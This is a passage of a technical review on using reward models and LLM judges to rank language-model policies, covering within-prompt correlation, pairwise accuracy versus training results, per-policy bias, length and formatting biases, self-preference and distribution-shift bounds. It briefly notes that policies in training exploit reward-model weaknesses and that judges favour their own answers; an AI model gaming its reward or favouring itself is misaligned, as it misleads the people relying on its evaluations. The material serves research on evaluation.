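The first of two reasons for the gap is that some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones. Differences between prompts made up 81 percent of the variation in the reference scores and 74 percent in GPT-5's. If a judge measures only how hard each prompt is, its scores will correlate well with the reference scores but will be useless for choosing among four answers to the same prompt. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.27.

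The other cause is ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same one in 67 percent of pairs. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and a judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and yields about 0.74 on average. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent and the captured improvement rose from 21 to 61 percent. But direct comparison did worse than single scores in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, so it isn't a general remedy.

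The same pattern appeared with five judges on a smaller sample. GPT-5.2 had an overall correlation of 0.87 and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69 percent of the possible improvement. Llama 3.3 70B had 0.31 and 0.23 and captured 19 percent. (The reference scores are themselves a stand-in for quality, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

Landesberg suggests that overall agreement can still be the right measure for ranking whole models. This is true of agreement between the models' average scores, but not of a correlation over single answers. When policies answer the same prompts, the difficulty of each prompt cancels out of their comparison, just as it does in best-of-n. A correlation of 0.47 that owes much to difficulty therefore overstates the judge's usefulness for both ranking policies and best-of-n. Ranking policies can still work with a weak signal within prompts, provided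 the signal is right on average and favors no policy, because errors average out over thousands of prompts. A best-of-n user who needs one answer depends on a single selection.

Easy cases inflate the numbers here, as they do for rankings of policies. For each prompt, the dataset included a fifth answer from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Adding these answers raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

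### A good evaluator can be a poor trainer

Training also depends on distinctions between answers to the same prompt. Frick and colleagues tested which of PPE's measurements predict how well a reward model works for training. They chose nine popular reward models that scored well on an earlier benchmark and used each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a policy more likely to produce chosen answers and less likely to produce rejected ones. The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored them all, and the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer came from a random position in the ranking, which was the same for all nine reward models. The rest of the training was identical. The nine trained policies then ran on Chatbot Arena under uninformative names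 for six days in September 2024, together with a few unmodified Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes.

| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the trained policy | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
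| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

The untrained base model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that users could see. One of the four was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best of all at ranking the 20 chatbots. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, the worst of the nine at that task, produced the fourth-best policy.

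Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted the trained policies' standing better than any other measurement. Its correlation with the Arena scores, calculated from the table, is about 0.7, compared with about −0.05 for the ability to rank models. Frick and colleagues got a slightly better prediction, 0.80, by looking mainly at the kinds of prompts on which a reward model was least accurate. They suspect that a policy in training will exploit any such weakness.

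They explain the main result by arguing that pairwise accuracy measures a finer skill. This fits the arithmetic, because a ranking of 20 models averages out the reward model's errors, while DPO trains the policy to imitate any wrong choice among 16 answers. The ranking also depends on differences between models from many companies, whereas the 16 answers all come from one model and are often similar.

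Evaluation and training therefore look like separate tasks, and a developer has no strong reason to use the same reward model for both. But the trial used a small sample of nine reward models and one base model. With nine data points, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and a measured correlation near zero is compatible with one from about −0.7 to 0.6. These ranges overlap, so the trial doesn't firmly establish even that accuracy is the better predictor. All nine were also strong reward models, which makes any correlation among them harder to find. Finally, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and methods that keep generating new ones may need other qualities in a reward model.

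### More evidence on accuracy and training

Malik and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm that generates new answers throughout training. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and guessing scores 25 percent on most of them. Of the 17 reward models they used for PPO, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at best-of-16 selection. Yet PPO with this reward model raised the policy's average on nine tests only from 54.1 to 54.5. Another reward model scored 49.8 on the benchmark and was among the weaker ones at best-of-16, but the policy trained with it averaged 60.2 on the same tests.

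The main cause was the mismatch of base models mentioned earlier. The first reward model was derived from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the second shared its base model with the policy. Other benchmarks also failed to reveal the problem. On the original RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024), the first scored 88.9 and the second 77.0. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

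Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied the question without human raters in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten versions of a reward model by reversing different shares of the preferences in its training data, then treated each version in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. They divided a policy's improvement in true reward after training on a copy by its improvement after training on the true reward itself. The amount by which this ratio falls short of one is called policy regret.

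Accuracy predicted this outcome with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. For PPO, the most informative test pairs contained one of the best answers and a middling one, since PPO pushes the policy toward the top of the range. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 with most measures. Real reward models have more systematic faults than random reversals, so accuracy probably predicts less in practice than it did here.

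*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) argues that plain accuracy penalizes reward models for errors that do little harm or even help. In reinforcement learning, an answer generally gains probability only if its score is above the policy's current average. If a reward model scores a bad answer higher than a good one, but both are below that average, the bad answer won't become more common, so the error does little harm. An error can help when a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely excellent ones. Rewarding the mediocre answers can keep the policy producing them for a long time, and wrongly giving them a very low score helps the policy move on to better ones.

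Their harm-aware accuracy therefore does not count a wrong order as an error when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a further reward model in place of human judgment. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

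An error that helps train a policy in this way still makes the reward model a less accurate evaluator. In one of their simulations, the true reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the rest. The policy learns faster when the reward model gives the mediocre answer −1 too. But that reward model would give the same score to a policy that always writes the mediocre answer and one that always writes bad answers.

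*R-Align* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing. The accuracy of their choices was a poor predictor of how well the policies they trained performed, but a score that also required sound reasons correlated with that performance at 0.95 on one benchmark. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason will presumably pick the wrong answer when the same reason favors it. This should also matter when reward models are used as evaluators, though the experiment covered only training.

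### Choosing an evaluator from a leaderboard

Most leaderboards for reward models report accuracy on single comparisons. What can someone who wants to rank policies learn from them?

A very low score is informative. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on deliberately reversed preferences, and their low benchmark scores revealed the flaw. One scored 6.1, and PPO with it lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. An evaluator near or below the guessing rate fails the first premise, and averaging then makes the ranking worse.

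Among judges that score decently on the leaderboard, a higher place is little evidence that a judge ranks policies better. Gao and colleagues ranked the same judges twice on the same human data, first by accuracy on single pairs and then by how well each judge ranked the systems behind the answers. The two orders differed substantially. The second was close to the order they got using Chatbot Arena data, which had different systems and prompts. Skill at ranking policies thus seems to be a fairly stable property of a judge that accuracy on pairs doesn't capture well.

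*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows that the ranking of judges also changes between MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-n performance well, with a correlation of 0.87, but other benchmarks have done poorly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 for RewardBench and similar tests. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual's tastes, had a correlation of only 0.26, though this was higher than that of two rival benchmarks. Part of the gap between these results and RewardBench 2's may come from the choice of reward models, since Malik's 113 covered a wide range of quality and large differences in quality are easier to detect than small ones.

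A published correlation with a human ranking of whole systems, such as PPE's, is much closer to what the reader needs, but it depends on the setup and on the policies ranked. In PPE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97 with the judging prompt from Arena Hard and 0.85 with the one from AlpacaEval, although its pairwise accuracy differed by only two points. If the policies were far apart in quality, a high correlation is little evidence that the evaluator can rank two similar checkpoints. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) adds that a good ranking can hide many disagreements on single items, and recommends checking both. These disagreements matter because errors that cancel out among today's systems may not cancel out for a new one.

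A developer can run a small test of this kind on five earlier versions of a product that people have already ranked. An evaluator that orders the versions at random will get at least nine of the ten pairs right only about 4 percent of the time, so a score that high is real evidence that the evaluator can rank them. However, the test only covers gaps as large as those between the five versions, and the next two candidates may well be closer in quality.

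## Bias toward particular policies

The third premise is that an evaluator's average error is about the same for every policy compared. Researchers have measured this error for dozens of policies, and it often differs enough between policies to reverse the ranking of two that are close in quality.

### Policy bias, random error and feature bias

The policy bias b(π) is the average of r̂ − r over a policy's answers. It is the part of an evaluator's error that remains after random error averages out. If the errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the random error in an average over 900 prompts is only about 0.01, so a policy bias of 0.05 would be about five times as large.

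*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes human raters as unbiased but noisy estimators of a system's quality, and automatic metrics as biased but steady ones. Suppose a developer collects 100 human ratings for each of two policies, again with a standard deviation of 0.3. The random error in the measured gap is then about 0.04. A steady evaluator whose biases toward the two policies differ by 0.02 would estimate the gap more accurately. Wei and Jia found that in machine translation, metrics beat human raters when there were few human judgments or when the two systems were close in quality.

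A bias toward a feature, such as length, causes policy bias only if the policies differ in that feature. Suppose an evaluator adds 0.02 to a response's score for every 100 words, and people don't care about length. If policy A writes 150 words on average and policy B writes 400, their biases are 0.03 and 0.08, so B gains an undeserved 0.05 over A. A developer can measure a policy bias without knowing which features cause it, by comparing the evaluator's average score for each policy with people's average score for it.

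### How an evaluator with 65 percent accuracy inverts a ranking

The example of 1,000 comparisons showed that an evaluator can put the worse policy first if it misjudges more of the better policy's wins. A formula shows when this happens. Let p be the share of comparisons that policy A truly wins against policy B, and let q_A and q_B be the shares of A's and B's wins that the evaluator judges correctly. It reports that A wins

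p·q_A + (1 − p)(1 − q_B).

Suppose policy A gives the better response on 55% of prompts (p = 0.55). The evaluator identifies the better response 60% of the time when it is A's (q_A = 0.60) and 72% of the time when it is B's (q_B = 0.72). It then scores A's response higher on 0.330 + 0.126 = 0.456 of prompts, so B appears to win, even though the evaluator's accuracy is 0.330 + 0.324 = 0.654.

With about 520 prompts, the false lead is already two standard errors wide, so a significance test would find the wrong policy significantly better. At these error rates, A comes out ahead only if it really wins more than about 69 percent of the comparisons. But a small improvement in q_A, from 0.60 to just over 0.68, would put A first with q_B still at 0.72.

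### JuStRank: 48 evaluators and 63 systems

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested 48 evaluators on this task. They collected answers from 63 systems, their word for policies, to the 500 prompts of Arena Hard, and scored all of the roughly 32,000 answers with each evaluator. Eight evaluators were reward models. The other 40 came from ten language models, each given four kinds of judging instruction: rate the answer from 0 to 100, choose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", say yes or no to whether it is good, or compare it with an answer from an early GPT-4. The reference was Chatbot Arena's ranking from 300,000 votes on difficult English prompts, which covered 59 of the systems.

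The best evaluator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with the five labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which over 59 systems leaves about 145 of the 1,711 pairs in the wrong order. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, reached 0.82. The instruction mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 gave an average tau of 0.75, and asking for yes or no gave 0.68. The method of combining scores made no significant difference overall, but with Mistral Large answering yes or no, averaging the scores gave a tau of 0.73 and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the resulting wins and losses gave 0.37.

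Many evaluators exaggerated the gaps between systems. When people preferred one system in about 80 percent of comparisons, the scores of Llama 3.1 405B tended to give that system a win rate above 90 percent. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and measure it with α, a parameter of a curve fitted to each evaluator's win rates. A value of 1 means the win rates match the human ones on average, and higher values mean they are closer to 0 or 1. One possible reason is that Arena voters disagree with each other, which pulls human win rates toward one half. Decisiveness distorts the size of a lead but helps with ranking, because a larger apparent lead takes fewer prompts to detect. Across the evaluators, α had a correlation of 0.55 with tau.

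To measure an evaluator's bias toward a system, the team took the system's win rate against each opponent according to the evaluator, subtracted the human win rate, and averaged the differences. An evaluator's decisiveness alone would make every strong system look overrated, so they first replaced each human win rate with the one that the fitted curve predicts. The standard deviation of the corrected biases across systems, δ, measures how much an evaluator's bias varies from system to system.

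| Evaluator | Kendall's tau | Decisiveness α | Spread of bias δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (reward model) | 0.82 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, five labels | 0.82 | 4.76 | 0.079 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (reward model) | 0.78 | 2.46 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, yes or no | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.061 |
| Eurus-RM-7B (reward model) | 0.63 | 2.49 | 0.138 |

A δ of 0.085 means a system's win rate is typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, even for the best reward model. Chance in the human votes can explain few of these differences, because each system had an average of about 3,800 votes, excluding ties. The correlation between δ and tau was −0.56, so evaluators with uneven biases tended to rank systems less accurately. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the team measured both quantities against the same votes. The range of the biases matters more than their standard deviation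 for guaranteeing the right order. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) proposes using this range to test translation metrics, after converting each metric's scores to the human rating scale.

Different evaluators often made the same mistakes. Most of them strongly overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. People ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank across evaluators was 38th. Averaging a panel of evaluators would not remove shared errors like these. Judges were less consistent in favoring their own answers. Llama 3 70B overrated itself by 14 points when rating from 0 to 100 but not at all when answering yes or no, and GPT-4o-mini showed no significant self-preference with any instruction.

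The main weakness of JuStRank is that the people and the evaluators judged answers to different prompts. The Arena data didn't include the prompts or answers behind the votes, so Gera and colleagues relied on Arena Hard's prompts being similar to those in Arena. If a system happens to be better at Arena Hard's 500 prompts than at the ones Arena visitors typed, the difference will look like bias. The results also cover only English and a general mix of tasks.

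Newer measurements don't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks language models by comparing each with one fixed model, the anchor. Averaged over different anchors, these rankings agreed far better with an automatic ranking from all possible pairings (tau of 0.90) than with Chatbot Arena's human ranking (0.48). The setup differs from JuStRank's, and agreement would also be lower if the models were similar in quality, so comparing the two papers' figures doesn't show that evaluators have become worse.

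### CHARM: correcting for an overrated policy

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models overrate Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned directly on preference data. They used five reward models to score the answers of 24 policies to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, then compared each policy's average score with its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, which measures how often people prefer it. The correlation was strongly positive for all five reward models, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO sometimes scored higher than policies that people clearly prefer to it.

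Elo ratings imply an expected share of wins. If the policy in question has rating E_O and the reference policy has E_R, the expected share is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_R − E_O)/400)).

SimPO was rated 1216 and GPT-4o-mini 1273, so people should prefer SimPO about 42 percent of the time. To measure how far a reward model's own win rate P̂ departs from this, Zhu and colleagues define the Mismatch Degree:

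MD = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

The denominator is the largest possible error, so MD ranges from 0 to 1. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had an MD of 0.64, which corresponds to a win rate of about 79 percent for SimPO. The other four reward models had MDs from 0.16 to 0.55.

To correct the bias, Zhu and colleagues have both policies answer 20,000 prompts and score the answers with the reward model. They then look for an offset Δ that brings SimPO's average predicted chance of winning to the expected 42 percent when added to all of its scores. Δ is negative for an overrated policy. They use the adjusted scores to relabel which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model on the new labels.

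This lowered the mismatch on the pair from 0.64 to 0.03. It also raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences in quality and varied formatting, from 69.9 to 71.5 percent. Training on the same pairs without the offset left accuracy at 70.0 percent. Training instead on a public set of real Arena votes lowered accuracy to 60.4 percent and left the mismatch at 0.46, perhaps because the set contained too few votes on overrated policies.

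The calibrated reward model's win rates also moved closer to the human ones for two policies not used in the calibration, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large. This suggests that the reward model learned something more general than a penalty for SimPO, but two policies are too few to rely on. The changes in the labels give some idea of what it learned. Before calibration, emojis were 2.38 times as common in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones; afterwards the ratio was 0.61. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87, and the ratio for length barely changed. Since the ratios for emojis and bold text both fell below 1, the correction may now penalize policies for emojis and bold text that users like.

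SimPO seems to be part of a wider pattern. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 policies on AlpacaEval, many small preference-optimized models reached the top 60, but most of them have no Elo rating that could confirm they were overrated. The mismatch for SimPO ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions, so a policy's bias can change with the mix of prompts even if the policy and the evaluator stay the same.

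Evaluators that reason before answering did better. Given 1,000 pairs of answers from SimPO and the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, Skywork-Critic, a judge trained on preferences, chose SimPO's answer 662 times. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, chose it 213 and 233 times. R1 may have favored V3 because they share a base model, but Qwen3-8B has a different one.

### Length, formatting and confidence

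The simplest source of policy bias is a feature that one policy shows more often than another. Length is the best-known example, but its effect now varies between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one that was either concise or about 480 words long. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer ones picked it more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

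LLM judges differ in the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded answers with text that added no facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the padded version by 44 and 40 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the short version by 12. *Reliability without Validity* finds almost no correlation between length and verdict on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Those judges include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, so a judge can appear neutral about length on ordinary answers and still reward padding. This matters most when the judge evaluates a new policy that has learned to pad its answers.

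Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, lists and bold text), four of the five chose the markdown version 73 to 97 percent of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on the same 30 pairs. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between most judges and the humans is wide.

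Confident wording is a third such feature. When Fein and colleagues opened a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average. A policy would lose points on every prompt where it admitted doubt.

### Shared ancestry and shared data

A reward model may also favor policies that resemble its base model. Malik and colleagues used reward models built on different base models to rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, and differences in training data didn't explain this. Base models themselves favor different answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models assign to words when asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The answer most typical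 of Llama was "Freedom", and the one most typical of Gemma was "Love".

Fein and colleagues looked for a more general sensitivity to style. For 4,800 answers, they measured how much more likely each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. They suspect the preference data is the cause. Public collections contain many answers from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so a reward model may learn to recognize those styles instead of quality. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they couldn't measure sensitivity to OpenAI's or Anthropic's styles because that requires access to those models' probabilities.

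The effect is much stronger among LLM judges that grade their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked the answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The five models in the middle of the overall ranking spanned only 1.25 positions, so using one of them as the sole judge could move it from the bottom of that group nearly to the top. Claude Opus 5 led by enough to stay first, and the two weakest models would have stayed near the bottom.

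Judges can also favor models related to them. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own texts 2.1 places above the midpoint and Gemini 3 Flash's 1.9 places above it, but ranked GPT-5's 1.2 places below it. *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that GPT and Claude judges favor their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges don't. A judge can also favor a model trained on data that the judge's relative wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures an average bias of 8.9 percent when the judge and the relative belong to the same series, and 2.8 percent when they come from different series. Touvron and colleagues suspected this kind of connection between Llama 2 and its reward models.

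Related models also make the same mistakes, which creates a bias unrelated to style. If a judge would get a question wrong, it will mark another model's identical wrong answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges therefore overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimate the accuracy of stronger ones. This makes measured differences between policies smaller than the real ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was good at catching weak models' errors but missed too many from strong models, whose answers were more similar to its own. Most judges still distinguished capable models from less capable ones, so the risk is again greatest when comparing policies of similar quality.

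### What length and style control removes

If the features are known, a developer can estimate their effect and subtract it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena did this for human votes. Style control adds a term for each feature to the Bradley–Terry formula for two models' strengths:

log-odds = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

For length, z is a normalized version of (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The strengths then estimate how the models would do if their styles were equal. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031 or less. After controlling for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

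The same regression can be applied to an evaluator's verdicts, and AlpacaEval offers a length-controlled version of its results. With length controlled, SimPO kept most of its advantage. It won 72.4 percent of its comparisons, while GPT-4o won 57.5 percent, even though people rated GPT-4o 69 Elo points higher. Style control raised Athene-70B's human rank on hard prompts from 11th to 7th, which suggests that length and markdown had helped its rivals more, so those features probably don't explain why JuStRank's evaluators overrated it either.

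A regression corrects only for the features included in it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the Arena's operators later added emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for loading time on a rival leaderboard. A regression can also overcorrect. LMSYS acknowledges that length may go along with real quality, for example when an answer to a reasoning question shows its steps. Controlling for length would then take deserved credit from a policy that explains its answers well.

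Fein and colleagues remove features inside the reward model instead. They average its activations over long answers, subtract the average over short ones, and treat the result as the direction in which the model represents length. They then delete the part of each activation along this direction before computing the score. This reduced the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. The method also worked for the penalty on uncertainty. But they classify sensitivity to particular models' styles as a bias that such a simple correction can't remove, because it is entangled with content.

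### Which human judgment is the target?

People reward style too, so some of this "bias" may be accurate prediction of their preferences. For example, an evaluator that ranks GPT-4o-mini sixth matches the Arena's raw-vote ranking from August 2024 but overrates the model by five places relative to the style-controlled ranking. A developer who wants to know which version users will choose should use raw votes as the reference, while one who wants to know which version gives better information may prefer the style-controlled ranking or expert ratings.

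This argument is a good defense of an evaluator whose preference for headings matches people's. It doesn't justify a reward model that gives SimPO 79 percent of wins where the raw votes imply 42 percent, because those votes already include people's preferences about style. It also doesn't explain why judges favor their own answers more than other judges favor those same answers.

The disagreement can be much larger if the target is factual accuracy or safety. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. An evaluator that closely matches popular preference can still be a poor measure of any of these.

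Human votes have two advantages as a reference: visitors to Chatbot Arena learn the models' names only after voting, so reputation can't sway them, and the site decides which models they compare. But the voters' standard can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people have become more demanding judges of language models. If so, a difference between ratings collected in different years could reflect a change in the voters rather than in the policies. Ratings from one period are safer, though small shifts seem to do little harm. Zhu and colleagues repeated their calibration with newer Elo ratings, in which the gap between SimPO and GPT-4o-mini had narrowed from 57 points to 38, and accuracy on RM-Bench was almost the same.

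Companies can also tune models to win votes. In April 2025 the Arena's operators said, in a statement that Willison reprinted, that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized "to optimize for human preference" without making this clear enough. The operators then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard as a separate entry.

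## Prompts and answers unlike those the reward model learned from

JuStRank and CHARM could measure an evaluator's bias toward a policy because people had already voted on that policy. A developer who has just trained a new policy has no votes on it. All the evidence about the reward model comes from older answers, often to different prompts, so the developer has to assume that the reward model works about as well on the new policy's answers.

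Policies trained on the evaluator's scores are a special case, because training pushes them toward answers the evaluator overrates. For now, this section considers only policies developed independently of the evaluator, perhaps by another team or from human demonstrations.

### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now handles. With a reward model, the prompts can shift, for example when a company whose preference data came mostly from programmers opens its assistant to lawyers. The answers can shift while the prompts stay the same, as when a new policy shows its reasoning at length and the old ones didn't. Raters can also change their minds about what they want, so the same answer to the same prompt now deserves a different score.

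*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates similar cases for agents that move around a small grid. Changing where an agent starts is roughly like changing the prompts. Another test keeps the same grid but lowers the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 to 1 and raises the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1. Hitting an obstacle was as bad as making 100,000 moves under the old rewards, but is only as bad as making ten under the new ones. An evaluator trained on the old rewards would still rank agents higher for taking very long detours to avoid obstacles.

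As a reward model ages, several of these changes usually happen together. Newer policies make fewer obvious mistakes, so an evaluator that learned to spot them has less to base its scores on. Users also ask better policies harder questions, and their standards may rise.

A shift can bias the ranking when it affects one policy more than the other, for example when a policy with an unfamiliar style is compared with one whose answers were in the training data. If the shift lowers the evaluator's accuracy equally for both policies, the comparison only needs more prompts.

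### A bound on the error

Suppose a developer has measured a reward model's error on answers from an old policy, the reference π_ref. How wrong can the reward model be about a new policy π on the same prompts?

Write e for the error r̂ − r on a single answer, and RMSE for its root mean square over the reference answers. The new policy's bias is the average of e over its answers:

V̂(π) − V(π) = E_π[e].

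This can be turned into a weighted average over the reference answers. Let w = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) be the density ratio, the number of times more likely an answer is under the new policy. An answer that the new policy writes three times as often has to count three times:

E_π[e] = E_ref[w·e].

The step requires that the reference policy has some chance of writing every answer the new one might write. Finally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

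|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ √E_ref[w²] × √E_ref[e²] = √C × RMSE.

C is the mean squared density ratio. It is 1 if the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favors answers that are rare in the reference data, so it measures how poorly those data cover the new policy. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound for RLHF in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They note that the RMSE usually can't be calculated from preference pairs, because it is defined against the true reward. To estimate it, a developer would need ratings of single answers on the same scale as the reward model's scores.

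### The bound for best-of-16

Best-of-n sampling is one of the few cases where C is easy to limit. Suppose one reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the reference policy, and a different one evaluates the result. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let F be the chance that a random reference answer scores no higher than y with the reward model that does the picking, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

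Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ = (F − F⁻)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹).

The first factor is π_ref(y | x), and the second is a sum of n terms that are each at most 1, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was under π_ref. The mean of w² over reference answers equals the mean of w over the new policy's answers, so C is also at most n.

For best-of-16, √C is at most 4. If the evaluator has an RMSE of 0.5 on ratings from 0 to 4, its average for the best-of-16 policy can be off by at most 2.0, half the scale. (A more careful calculation gives C ≤ n²/(2n − 1), about 8.3 here, which lowers the limit to about 1.4.)

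The difference between the new policy's bias and the reference's, E_ref[(w − 1)·e], is what matters for ranking them, and it is at most √(C − 1) × RMSE. The free constant for each prompt cancels here too, because w − 1 averages to zero on every prompt.

The mix of prompts can change too, and Tang and colleagues show that the factor for prompts multiplies the factor for answers. Suppose 5 percent of the labelled prompts were about coding, but 50 percent of the new ones are. Coding prompts are then 10 times as common as before and the rest about half as common, so the mean squared ratio is 5.3 and its square root is 2.3. For best-of-16, this raises the limit on the error from 2.0 to about 4.6, which is larger than the whole rating scale and so guarantees nothing.

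### Why the bound is rarely useful as a number

The bound describes a worst case. Its two sides are equal only if the error is proportional to the density ratio, so that the reward model errs in the same direction on every answer and errs most on the answers whose probability the new policy has raised most. Errors unrelated to the difference between the policies mostly cancel.

Still, C and the RMSE alone are not enough to rule out the worst case. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* for choosing good answers with an imperfect reward model. For any method of choosing and any C of 16 or more that the reference policy allows, there is a case where the chosen answers fall short of a better policy's by at least a quarter of √C × RMSE. Avoiding this shortfall requires further assumptions about where the reward model errs.

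C is also practically impossible to compute for most pairs of policies. It requires the probability of each answer under both policies, and these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Even when they are, small differences compound over a long text. If the new policy makes each word of a 500-word answer 5 percent more likely than the reference policy does, the whole answer becomes about 40 billion times more likely. A few such answers can dominate C, yet a sample from the reference policy will almost never contain one. If the new policy can produce an answer that the reference policy never does, C is infinite.

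KL divergence is easier to estimate than C, but it gives only a lower limit on C, which is at least e raised to the KL. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL for best-of-16 is at most 1.84. At a KL of 10, C is at least 22,000, so an RMSE of 0.5 would allow an error of 74 on a scale with a maximum of 4.

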